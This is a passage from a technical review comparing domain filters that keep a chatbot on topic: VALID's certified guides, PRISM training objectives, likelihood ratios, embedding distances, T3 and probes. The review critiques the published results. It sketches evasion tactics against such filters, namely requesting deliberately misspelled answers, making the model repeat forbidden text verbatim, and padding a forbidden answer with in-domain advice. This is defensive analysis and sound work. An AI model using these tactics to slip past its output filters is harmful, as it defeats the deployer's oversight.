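| 1,000 nats | 100% | 54% | 0.009% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A smaller β delays the fading. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and proved that its gradient becomes that of gradient ascent as β approaches zero. The paper's main experiments use a β of 0.1.

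### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is a standard way to tune chatbots on human preferences. It normally takes two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and widens the gap between their likelihoods. PRISM-DPO pairs a random permitted answer y_w with a random out-of-domain answer y_l. With r_w and r_l as their likelihoods relative to the reference model, the loss is

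L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l)],

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^-t).

The loss depends only on the margin Δ = log r_w − log r_l. A guide that lowers the log-likelihood of the out-of-domain answer by 100 nats and leaves that of the permitted answer unchanged gets the same loss as a guide that lowers them by 150 and 50 nats. This loss has no cross-entropy term to keep permitted answers likely, so the deployer may need a higher k.

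The DPO gradient is the difference between the two answers' gradients, multiplied by a weight of β · σ(−βΔ). Divided by its starting value, this weight is 2/(1 + e^(βΔ)), which is the NPO formula with the margin in place of the fall, so the table above also applies to DPO. As β approaches zero, the DPO gradient becomes proportional to the PRISM-GA gradient, so the two objectives differ mainly in when they stop.

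Random pairing also lets DPO learn from differences other than quality. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, so the difference between them has to come from quality. A medical abstract and a ChatGPT reply about holidays differ in subject, length, style and author, and the guide can use any of these differences to widen the margin between them.

### Binary classification

PRISM-BC stops treating the guide as a model of text. It adds a new output layer that produces a single score s for the whole answer, then trains the guide to give high scores to permitted answers (z = 1) and low scores to out-of-domain ones (z = 0). The standard binary cross-entropy loss is

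L_BC = −E[z · log σ(s) + (1 − z) · log(1 − σ(s))].

The equation Zhang and colleagues print lacks the logarithm in its first term. This is probably a misprint, since they call it the binary cross-entropy loss, but it would matter in code. For a permitted answer with a badly wrong score of −5, the standard loss has a gradient of size 0.993. The printed version's gradient is only 0.0066, so training would hardly correct the mistake.

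With the standard loss, the gradient with respect to s is σ(s) − z, which is large while the guide's classification is wrong and shrinks once it is right. The guide doesn't have to predict the words of an answer, so training can concentrate on whatever separates the two sets.

The score replaces the likelihood in VALID's test, though Zhang and colleagues don't explain the conversion. The score is not the probability of a text, and this affects what a certificate based on it means.

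### The record of these objectives in machine unlearning

Gradient ascent and NPO come from machine unlearning, the problem of making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, such as private records. Retraining the model without those examples would do this properly, but it takes too much compute when the model is large.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe how gradient ascent fails at this task. They used TOFU, a test set with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The model first learns about all of them and then has to forget some. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent's results peaked at the sixth update and then declined sharply. The same happened with an extra term to preserve knowledge of the other authors, which gives a loss of the same form as PRISM-GA. Models unlearned in this way tend to repeat words or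 write gibberish, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Developers can avoid it by stopping early, but the right moment varies between cases with no clear pattern.

They attribute the collapse to how fast the weights move. In a simple logistic regression model, they prove that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a preserving term was the only method they tested that convincingly made the model forget 10% of the fictitious authors while keeping most of its general ability.

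Papers from 2025 and 2026 report that plain gradient ascent is unstable. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that it can make weights and gradients grow without limit, and proposes passing the trained adapter weights through a bounded function. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) redirects the training by adding safe answers. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) left plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods because the loss on text the model should keep exploded within tens of steps. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that gradient ascent does not reverse the original training, and cites work that achieves similar forgetting without it.

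Papers agree less about the combined loss that PRISM-GA uses, which unlearning researchers call GradDiff. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) cites experiments in which it was more reliable than gradient ascent alone, and *Crossing the Margin Cliff* finds that the preserving term keeps it at a stable point. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports gibberish output even with such a term. Papers also disagree about NPO. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) says its floor makes the process more stable, while *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) says that it, like gradient ascent, causes uncontrolled optimisation and severe loss of ability.

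These conclusions don't carry over directly to a guide, because a guide only scores text. An unlearned model still has to generate text, and it should treat the forgotten facts as a model never trained on them would. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore prefer a moderate change that levels off. It doesn't matter if a guide would generate gibberish, and its certificates get tighter the further the likelihood of forbidden text falls. A guide trained by gradient ascent fails only if it can no longer score permitted text well.

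PRISM-GA has some protection against this. The cross-entropy term keeps permitted answers likely, the adapters are small, and training stops after one pass (about 600 to 1,250 updates, depending on how the two sets share a batch).

A loss with an adjustable floor might be safer. *BLADE* (2026), another unlearning method, raises the entropy H of the model's next-token predictions with the loss max(0, τ log V − H), where V is the vocabulary size and τ sets the target. The gradient is zero once the entropy reaches τ log V. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and τ close to 1, a guide trained this way would give each forbidden token a probability of about 1/128,000, or 17 bits of surprisal. At k = 2, the certified limit for a 100-token answer would then be about 10^-450, far tighter than any deployer needs. Zhang and colleagues did not try this kind of objective.

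### Results on familiar out-of-domain text

The main test uses new examples from the same sources as the training data. L, the thresholds and the single try are the same as in the test of the untuned guide. The results below are for the datasets' reference answers.

| Guide | Permitted answers refused | Out-of-domain answers refused | AUC | Median constriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 3.1% | 19.6% | 0.286 | −365 |
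| From scratch, 20,000 pairs | 4.1% | 96.4% | 0.995 | 183 |
| From scratch, 200,000 pairs | 2.7% | 92.4% | 0.990 | 155 |
| PRISM-GA | 1.6% | 96.8% | 0.997 | 14,997 |
| PRISM-NPO | 1.2% | 98.0% | 0.997 | 94 |
| PRISM-DPO | 1.6% | 97.5% | 0.996 | 48 |
| PRISM-BC | 0.1% | 100% | 1.0 | 3,217 |

All four objectives corrected the untuned guide's inverted ranking, raising its AUC from 0.286 to at least 0.996. The trained parameters numbered half a percent of the guide's total. Developers can therefore correct a pretrained model's tendency to assign high likelihood to out-of-domain text, at least for the kinds of text in the training set.

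The advantage over the from-scratch guides is much smaller, since those guides were already close to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and a 0.4 percentage point difference in refusals is about four answers in a thousand.

The guides differed more on the answers that L wrote to the same prompts.

| Guide | Permitted answers refused | Out-of-domain answers refused | AUC | Median constriction |
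|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 7.4% | 8.7% | 0.264 | −275 |
| From scratch, 20,000 pairs | 8.7% | 91.4% | 0.964 | 270 |
| From scratch, 200,000 pairs | 9.4% | 90.5% | 0.959 | 264 |
| PRISM-GA | 3.1% | 97.6% | 0.993 | 8,545 |
| PRISM-NPO | 3.3% | 92.3% | 0.990 | 87 |
| PRISM-DPO | 5.8% | 95.0% | 0.984 | 50 |
| PRISM-BC | 8.6% | 98.5% | 0.983 | 2,643 |

PRISM-GA has the clearest lead over the from-scratch guides. It refused about a third as many permitted answers as they did and caught more of the answers that weren't permitted. The detection rate reported for PRISM-NPO may be wrong, because Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.960, which would require a detection rate of about 95%. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms in one number.

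PRISM-BC refused 8.6% of the permitted answers that L wrote, but only 0.1% of the reference answers. The training data may explain the difference. The permitted examples come from biomedical research, while chatbots wrote about 70% of the out-of-domain examples. A classifier could partly learn to treat a chatbot's style as a sign of the wrong domain, and so refuse some of L's medical answers too. We could test this by adding L's own medical answers to the permitted set, as Emde and colleagues did in the last stage of training their guide.

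Zhang and colleagues write that PRISM consistently beats VALID in detection and in the tightness of its bounds, but their figures don't support the claim about bounds for the NPO and DPO guides. In both tests, those guides had a lower median constriction than either from-scratch guide.

### The scale of the constriction figures

Zhang and colleagues define "Median CR" as the median of a plain ratio of two probabilities, which can't be negative. They report −365 for the untuned guide, so the published numbers must be logarithms.

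Zhang and colleagues probably use base 10, because they take the measure from Emde and colleagues, who report it in base 10. The figures for the guide that both groups tested also fit base 10. Its median was 19 on SQuAD answers at the best threshold for detection, and 155 on the newer mixture of SQuAD and chatbot replies. The ratio's logarithm grows with the length of the answer, so if both medians are in base 10, the typical answer in the mixture would be about eight times as long as the typical SQuAD answer. If a SQuAD answer has about 20 tokens, that makes 160, an ordinary length for a chatbot reply. If the newer median used natural logarithms, the length would be about 70 tokens, and with base 2 about 50, which seems short. This comparison is only indirect evidence, because the distance per token may also differ between the two sets.

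With base-10 logarithms, PRISM-NPO's figure of 94 means that the certified limit for a typical out-of-domain answer is 10^94 times lower than the probability L gives it. With natural logarithms, the factor would be about 10^41, which is still a strong constriction. The guides rank in the same order in any base, but the ranking doesn't show whether PRISM-GA's figure of 14,997 is more useful to a deployer than 94.

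### Testing the account of the gradients

The constriction figures fall in the order expected from the gradients. With gradient ascent, the gradient on out-of-domain answers never fades, and the figure is by far the largest. The NPO and DPO gradients fade at the same rate when β is 0.1, and their figures are small and close together. PRISM-BC isn't comparable because its score is on a different scale.

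Zhang and colleagues also trained PRISM-DPO with other values of β, which allows a more direct test. The second column of this table, calculated from the weight formula, gives the margin at which the gradient's weight has dropped to 0.009% of its starting value.

| β | Margin at which training nearly stops | Permitted answers refused | Out-of-domain answers refused | Median constriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
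| 0.5 | 20 nats | 15.8% | 78.5% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 100 nats | 1.6% | 97.5% | 48 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 nats | 5.6% | 99.6% | 806 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 nats | 3.7% | 99.2% | 892 |

If fading were the only limit, constriction would grow in proportion to the stopping margin. Between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the margin grows fivefold and the constriction 5.4-fold. With the next reduction in β, the margin grows tenfold and the constriction 17-fold, which is more than predicted. With the last reduction, the margin again grows tenfold, but the constriction grows by only 11%. Training most likely ended before the guide got anywhere near a margin of 10,000 nats, so something other than β limited the constriction.

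The absolute sizes fit less well. The median was −365 for the untuned guide and 48 for the DPO guide with β = 0.1. Unless the threshold fell a great deal, the log-likelihood of a typical out-of-domain answer dropped by around 400, which is well over 100 nats in any of the three logarithm bases.

The answers' log-likelihood could fall past the point where, under the formula, training has nearly stopped, for several reasons. All the answers share the same adapter weights, so an update aimed at the few that are still too likely will also make the rest less likely. The AdamW optimiser scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which partly makes up for shrinking gradients. The code might also average the log-likelihood over tokens instead of summing it, in which case a given β would allow a much larger fall for the whole answer.

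A small β in the sweep should do little to slow training. The DPO gradient contains β as a factor, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that AdamW is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss.

DPO with a very small β is nearly the same as gradient ascent, but at β = 0.001 its constriction was still only 892, compared with 14,997 for PRISM-GA after fewer passes through the data. A constriction of 892 in base 10 is about 2,050 nats, and at that point DPO still weights the gradient at 23% of its starting value. The shrinking gradient weight therefore explains only part of the gap. Gradient ascent might also speed up as the model's weights grow, as the proofs in *Stable Forgetting* suggest, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

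Zhang and colleagues interpret the sweep as a fundamental trade-off, in which a low β improves the certificates but makes detection less stable. The trade-off looks mild. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the share of permitted answers refused by 2.1 percentage points and the share of out-of-domain answers refused by 1.7, while the F1 score went from 0.979 to 0.978. The same change made the logarithm of the constriction ratio 19 times as large. The highest value, β = 0.5, was worst on every measure.

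This weakens their suggestion that a reference model may keep the guide from learning a sharp boundary, which they based on NPO and DPO doing worse than the other two objectives. They compared the methods at β = 0.1, which is a poor choice for certification. At β = 0.001, PRISM-DPO has more than four times the constriction of the from-scratch guides on the log scale. They didn't publish a sweep of β for NPO, which should also move towards gradient ascent as β falls.

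### A different guide and a different domain

To check whether PRISM depends on one model family, Zhang and colleagues tested the two best objectives again with Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model from Alibaba, as the guide.

| Guide and objective | Permitted answers refused | Out-of-domain answers refused | Median constriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, PRISM-BC | 0.1% | 100% | 3,217 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, PRISM-BC | 0.1% | 100% | 54,580 |
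| Llama-3.2-1B, PRISM-GA | 1.6% | 96.8% | 14,997 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, PRISM-GA | 10.4% | 98.4% | 25,831 |

They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of guide. That is fair for detection with binary classification, although their text gives a false positive rate of about 0.001% and their table gives 0.1%. It is doubtful for gradient ascent. If both guides were tested on the same answers, the Qwen guide refused more than six times as many permitted answers as the Llama guide, while its constriction was higher. This pattern would be expected if gradient ascent had gone too far and begun to damage the guide's scores for permitted text. The smaller model or an unlucky threshold could also explain it, and a single run isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

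The other check used Shakespeare's plays as the permitted domain, following the setup of Emde and colleagues.

| Guide | Permitted text refused | Out-of-domain text refused | Median constriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1.4% | 95.2% | 206 |
| PRISM-GA | 0% | 99.3% | 14,062 |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.7% | 96.6% | 43 |
| PRISM-DPO | 2.1% | 94.5% | 38 |
| PRISM-BC | 0% | 100% | 2,079 |

The pattern is the same as in medicine. Gradient ascent and binary classification did best, and the two methods with a reference model had less constriction than the from-scratch guide. PRISM-DPO was worse than the from-scratch guide on all three measures. Zhang and colleagues chose Shakespeare as a domain with fuzzy boundaries, but the old Bible is the only out-of-domain text close to Shakespeare in style, and they give no separate result for the Bible.

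### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues attribute PRISM's advantage to what the guide learned in pretraining. Their experiments can't establish this, because a PRISM guide differs from a from-scratch guide in both its starting weights and its training data.

| Starting weights | No further training | Permitted text only | Permitted and out-of-domain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not meaningful | VALID guides | not tested |
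| Pretrained | untuned Llama | not tested | PRISM guides |

The most important missing case is a pretrained guide that gets further training on permitted text alone. It would need no negative examples, so it would keep the main practical advantage of VALID while using what the model learned in pretraining. The mixture argument gives some reason to doubt that this would work, since nothing in training on medical answers specifically lowers the likelihood of tax advice. Arora, Huang and He tested GPT-2 models trained this way, and the results ranged from poor to excellent depending on the pair of datasets. Emde and colleagues trained all their guides from scratch, so their results don't settle the question either.

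The other missing case is a from-scratch guide that also learns from the 20,000 out-of-domain answers. The PRISM guides had seen thousands of labelled examples from the sources used in the test, while the from-scratch guides had seen none. Labelled examples alone can be very effective, as they were for the word-count classifier in the encyclopedia test by Arora, Huang and He. A small classifier trained from scratch might therefore match PRISM-BC on familiar text. If it did, most of PRISM-BC's performance there would be due to the negative examples.

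The PRISM guide is also more than five times as large as the one Emde and colleagues released. Even without such differences between guides, results on familiar text could not settle the question of meaning, because guides trained from scratch already score close to the maximum there. Pretraining should help most on subjects missing from the negative examples and on false answers written in the right style.

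## The case for using the pretrained model differently

A pretrained model makes a poor guide because it assigns high likelihood to off-topic text. But a likelihood ratio compares the guide's score with a second model's score, and a pretrained model's breadth is an advantage in that second role. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares a pretrained model with a copy of itself fine-tuned on permitted text. Other researchers detect off-topic text using a pretrained model's internal representations instead of likelihood. These methods often detect well, but none of them provides VALID's limit for every prompt.

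### The pretrained model as a stand-in for outside text

The score for a text x is

S(x) = p_pre(x) / p_ft(x),

where p_pre is the pretrained model and p_ft the fine-tuned copy. A high score marks the text as out-of-domain. Suppose the pretrained model gives 0.08 per token to both a medical answer and a tax answer, and that fine-tuning on medical text changes these figures to 0.12 and 0.07. The medical answer then scores −0.58 bits per token and the tax answer 0.19. A threshold of zero separates them, although the pretrained model found them equally likely.

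The justification is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_in be the distribution of permitted texts and p_out the distribution of outside texts. Among all filters that refuse no more than a fixed share of permitted texts, the one that refuses the texts with the highest ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) catches the most outside texts. Nobody knows p_out, so any method needs a substitute for it. A filter that uses only the likelihood under p_in implicitly assumes that all strings are equally probable outside the domain. But nearly all strings are gibberish, while the outside texts a filter needs to catch are coherent language. A model pretrained on trillions of words of coherent language is therefore a more realistic substitute for p_out.

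The pretrained model also covers the permitted domain, but this does no harm. If permitted text makes up a share π of its corpus and the model fits that corpus perfectly, then p_pre = π·p_in + (1 − π)·p_out, where p_out is the rest of the corpus. Dividing by p_in gives

p_pre/p_in = π + (1 − π) · p_out/p_in.

The right-hand side rises whenever p_out/p_in rises, so both ratios rank texts in the same order. However, the lemma's guarantee applies only to texts drawn at random from the rest of the corpus, but an attacker chooses the subject and the wording.

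### Results when the domain changes

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. They trained small adapters for 10 to 20 passes over the data, kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out text, and averaged their results over five runs. The table gives AUCs for Llama-2 7B.

| Outside text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
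| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs, many genres (MNLI) | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| Image captions (Multi30K) | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |

The very low figures for likelihood mostly reflect text length. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues do not correct likelihood for the number of tokens, so a short sentence scores far higher than a long post, whatever either is about. They attribute the inversion to the length of the newsgroup posts, saying that language models tend to give short sentences higher likelihood. When the outside texts were IMDB reviews, which are also long, likelihood ranked the two sets in the right order. These results are therefore weak evidence that outside text is more predictable per token for a broad model.

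Differences in text length may also make the ratio look more effective than it is. Suppose fine-tuning made every English text 0.3 bits per token more likely, regardless of topic. A 300-token post would then score −90 bits and a 20-token sentence −6, so the ratio would separate them perfectly without using any information about their subject. The AUC of 1.000 on IMDB suggests that the ratio detects more than length, but per-token scores would be a fairer test.

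It is also unclear which model produced the likelihood column. The paper's notation suggests it was the pretrained model, which was not trained on what counts as permitted. If so, some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning rather than the comparison. Scores from the fine-tuned model alone would show whether it does.

### Nearby topics and spam

A chatbot's off-topic answers usually resemble its permitted ones in style, so tests are more relevant when their in-domain and out-of-domain texts are also similar. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used three collections of short requests to virtual assistants, with some kinds of request treated as out-of-domain. In SNIPS, one of the three collections, these were requests for weather forecasts and restaurant bookings.

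| Data | Likelihood | Ratio with a noised background model | Pretrained-to-fine-tuned ratio | Method using request labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.883 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The second column of figures gives results for the older ratio of Gangal and colleagues, rerun on the same data. Replacing their noised background model with a pretrained model improved all three results. The last column is for a method that also learns from labels giving the type of each permitted request. It did much better on CLINC150, where the labels carry a lot of information because there are 150 permitted types. A deployer with well-organised training data might do better using the labels.

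The ratio did less well on some kinds of spam. With Llama-2 7B fine-tuned only on legitimate messages, it reached an AUC of 0.991 on the Enron emails, compared with 0.721 for likelihood, but on text messages it reached 0.866, compared with 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that this breaks the assumption that outside text is natural language. A pretrained model also finds misspellings unlikely, so both likelihoods fall and their ratio separates spam from legitimate messages less well. An attacker can exploit this weakness in a chatbot's filter by asking for an answer in deliberately misspelled words. When the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model in the ratio on spam, the AUC rose to at least 0.998 on all four spam datasets, but the method then needed negative examples, as PRISM does.

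### Questions and answers

In the tests closest to a chatbot setting, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used Llama-2 models that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. Short questions carry little information about their subject, so the researchers had the fine-tuned model answer each question first. They then computed the ratio for the question, the answer alone, both together, and the answer given the question.

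| Permitted domain | Outside questions | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | SQuAD | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| School mathematics | BoolQ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Law | SQuAD | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | SQuAD | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Medicine | BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

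These results are far weaker than those for newsgroups. The best version of the ratio also changes with the domain, so a deployer would need examples of out-of-domain questions to choose one. By AUC, the answer-only ratio came first in only 3 of the 18 comparisons by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, all on law, although they write that it consistently outperforms the others. A better reason to choose it is that it never inverted the ranking badly. Its lowest AUC was 0.496, while each of the others fell to about 0.2 or below in at least one comparison.

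Some of the difficulty arises because a fine-tuned model can answer out-of-domain questions in the style of its domain. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model divided 30 states by 50, multiplied the result by 50 again and gave 30 as its answer. The question is outside the domain, but the answer reads like a solution to a school problem, so the fine-tuned model assigns it a high likelihood. VALID has less of this problem because a general model writes its answers. The inverted results for questions may arise because developers often train chat models to predict only the answers, which doesn't specifically train them to assign a higher likelihood to in-domain questions.

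### Model size

A 2022 study by Jin and colleagues tried the same ratio with GPT-2, and it did worse than contrastive learning. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since their models are much larger and trained on far more text. They report results only for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the larger models are not generally better. Llama-2 13B did slightly better than the 7B model on SNIPS (0.995 against 0.993) and slightly worse on CLINC150 (0.915 against 0.917). On text-message spam, its AUC was 0.810, against 0.866 for the 7B model. The ratio may well need a model larger than GPT-2, but showing this would require testing a series of sizes from one family on the same data.

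### How this ratio differs from VALID's

VALID's ratio, L(y|x)/G(y), also has a broad model on top and a specialist underneath. The main difference is that L reads the prompt and G doesn't. Adding and subtracting log2 L(y) splits VALID's score into two parts:

log2 [L(y|x)/G(y)] = log2 [L(y|x)/L(y)] + log2 [L(y)/G(y)].

The first part is the pointwise mutual information between prompt and answer, which has nothing to do with the topic. The second part is Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' ratio if G is a fine-tuned copy of L. Their method therefore removes the first part, which made an untuned guide reject specific answers and release vague ones. Entropy still cancels, as it does in any ratio of two models' likelihoods.

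Testing p_pre(y)/p_ft(y) instead also removes VALID's certificate. VALID's proof works because the filter tests L(y|x), the same probability with which the system drafts the answer. A filter that tests p_pre(y)/p_ft(y) ignores the prompt, so it always makes the same decision about a given answer. If it refuses a text, no prompt can make the system release that text, which amounts to an atomic certificate of zero. If it accepts a forbidden text, the probability of releasing that text has no limit below 1, because an attacker can tell L to repeat it word for word. Under VALID, the same instruction raises L(y|x) and makes a refusal more likely. If the unprompted filter accepts even one forbidden answer in the test sample, it therefore has no useful domain certificate, while VALID still has a limit for that answer.

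An attacker could also look for such texts. Suppose fine-tuning has made medical text half a bit per token more likely, and a forbidden answer has a total score of 20 bits. Adding just over 40 tokens of ordinary medical advice brings the total below zero, so a filter with a threshold of zero releases the forbidden part along with the advice.

### A guide tuned only on permitted text

The ratio p_pre/p_ft needs no forbidden examples, so p_ft might serve as VALID's guide. The theorem would hold, as it does for any G, but good detection by the ratio doesn't guarantee tight limits, because the ratio measures how much fine-tuning changed a text's likelihood, while the certified limit depends on the likelihood after fine-tuning.

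The mixture argument suggests how large the difference could be. Suppose fine-tuning only changes the weight the model gives to each domain, and cuts the weight of tax advice by a factor of a million. This adds about 20 bits to the surprisal of a tax answer, or 0.2 bits per token if the answer has 100 tokens. In the earlier example with a pretrained guide, the medical answer and the forbidden tax answer both had a log ratio of 0.32 bits per token. The tax answer would now have 0.52, so a threshold of 0.32 would separate the two. The certified limit for the tax answer would then be a million times lower than L's own probability for it, however long the answer was. The specialist guide's limit was 10^40 times lower, and that factor grows with the length of the answer. Differences of several bits caused by the prompt could also easily hide a difference of 0.2 bits per token.

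Real fine-tuning may do more than change weights, because a model that trains for many passes on medical text can become worse at predicting text on other subjects, which would lower that text's likelihood at every token. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell how much this helps. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report how well their scores rank texts, but not the fine-tuned model's likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues left this kind of guide out of their comparison when they tested PRISM, but the results on newsgroups and assistant requests are a good reason to try it.

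### Distances between embeddings

A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar features get embeddings that are close together. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used this to detect out-of-domain text without likelihoods. They computed embeddings for the permitted training texts with RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, and scored each new text by how far its embedding was from those.

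One of their scores is the distance to the k-th nearest permitted text. The other is the Mahalanobis distance,

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the new text's embedding, μ is the average embedding of a class of permitted texts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the permitted embeddings. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where permitted texts vary little. The score uses the nearest class.

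With 20 Newsgroups as the permitted domain, both distances had an AUC of 1.000 against six of the seven outside datasets and about 0.99 against IMDB. The pretrained model's breadth helped here too, since it already grouped texts by domain before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it to classify newsgroup topics split the newsgroup texts into smaller groups, with gaps where outside texts could land. Distances and ratios both score close to the maximum on the newsgroup data, so these results can't show which method is better.

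The method did much worse when permitted and outside texts came from the same source, which is closer to a chatbot's situation. On news stories divided by category, the nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUC of 0.816 and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.550. Fine-tuning on the permitted categories raised these to 0.925 and 0.877. An answer's embedding doesn't depend on the prompt, so a distance filter has the same gap as the unprompted ratio and puts no limit on a forbidden text it accepts.

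### Trust The Typical

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) developed this approach into a safety filter called T3. They apply the idea of a typical set to embeddings instead of likelihoods, and model what safe prompts look like without training on harmful ones. They object that likelihood ratios take a lot of computation, and that using them assumes the pretrained model covers every kind of anomaly. The spam results give some support to the second objection.

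T3 works in three stages.

1. Three pretrained encoders turn each prompt into three embeddings.
2. For each embedding, T3 computes four features from its nearest neighbours. They describe whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhood of any safe reference prompt, how many such neighbourhoods contain it, and whether, and in what proportion, safe prompts fall within its own neighbourhood.
3. A statistical model fitted to the twelve features of safe prompts gives the new prompt an anomaly score. Ganguly and colleagues tried a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe data.

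The safe data was about 40,000 prompts from three public instruction datasets. The size of a new prompt's neighbourhood depends on the other prompts in the test set, so the same prompt can score differently in a different test set.

The table compares both versions of T3 with DuoGuard and PolyGuard, two classifiers trained to recognise harmful text. OffensEval contains offensive social media posts, and the other datasets cover harmful requests and attacks.

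| Harmful test set | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class | DuoGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.827 | 0.783 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.824 | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.682 | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.860 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.853 | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.842 | 0.801 |

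T3 detects offensive posts very well but is mediocre on several sets of harmful requests. Much of this difference may be due to the choice of safe examples, which came from the same instruction datasets that T3 learned from. Even a harmless social media post is unlike an instruction, whereas a harmful request in plain English looks much more like a safe one. A trained classifier did better than T3 on four of the seven sets. On OR-Bench, which tests whether a filter wrongly refuses safe prompts that look risky, T3 reached an AUC of up to 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931.

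Ganguly and colleagues also overstate T3's advantage in avoiding false alarms. When T3 caught 95% of the OffensEval posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts. They compare this with 75.2% for the best baseline, but their own results include a lower figure, 51.7%, for Perspective API, a commercial moderation service. On another set of hateful posts, the false alarm rates were 3.5% for T3 and 10.7% for Perspective API. T3's rate is still lower on both sets, by factors of about 26 and 3.

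A health service could replace the general prompts with medical ones and use T3 as a topic filter. T3's AUC averaged close to 0.90 with about 1,000 safe examples, so the service might not need much data, but Ganguly and colleagues didn't test such a narrow domain.

T3's theorems describe the average values of the four features when test prompts come from the same distribution as the safe ones, and how those averages shift when they don't. They give no guarantee that holds for every prompt, and an attacker needs only one prompt that scores as typical. T3's main tests examine the prompt, which the attacker writes, so they don't limit what the chatbot may answer once a prompt has passed. The system can also check answers, which adds about 6% to the running time on 5,000 prompts when it checks every 20 tokens, but an answer that passes still has no certified limit.

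### Topic and safety classifiers

The most direct alternative is to train a classifier on examples of in-domain and out-of-domain text. PRISM's classifier variant replaces the guide with such a classifier. Outside VALID, a classifier can use the prompt, the answer or the general model's internal activations as input.

Delcourt, Baek and colleagues describe a small experiment of the last kind in a LessWrong post. They trained linear classifiers (probes) on the activations of Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters as the models read exam questions. At the best layers, the probes distinguished questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics from other questions with over 90% accuracy. The probes greatly reduced out-of-scope answers with little effect on permitted ones, whereas instructions in the prompt were unreliable and often made the models worse at their permitted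 task. So a pretrained model that would answer questions on almost any subject also represents the subject in its activations, and a simple classifier can use this information.

In an earlier study, which Delcourt and colleagues summarise, Yunis and colleagues also found that probes reject off-topic requests well, though with more false refusals. Combining ordinary fine-tuning with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations of unwanted content, worked better against adversarial prompts.

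Ready-made safety classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, sort prompts and answers into categories of harm. They can complement a topic filter but can't replace one, since a harmless question about tax returns is still off-topic for a health bot.

A classifier that takes only the answer as input gives the same all-or-nothing protection as the unprompted ratio. A probe that uses the model's activations gives weaker protection, because the attacker's prompt affects them. A text that the probe blocks after one prompt may pass after another, so the filter doesn't certify a limit even for answers it has blocked before. Emde and colleagues note more generally that detectors of out-of-domain text can work very well in tests without guaranteeing anything about the model's behaviour.

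A deployer can still add any of these detectors to VALID without losing the certificate. If the system releases an answer only when both filters accept it, the answer has still passed VALID's test, and the second filter can only lower the chance of release, so the proof holds. The combined system does refuse more permitted answers. If VALID refuses 10% of them and the detector refuses 3%, the combined system refuses up to 13% on a single try.

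## Dispute over unfamiliar, disguised and false answers

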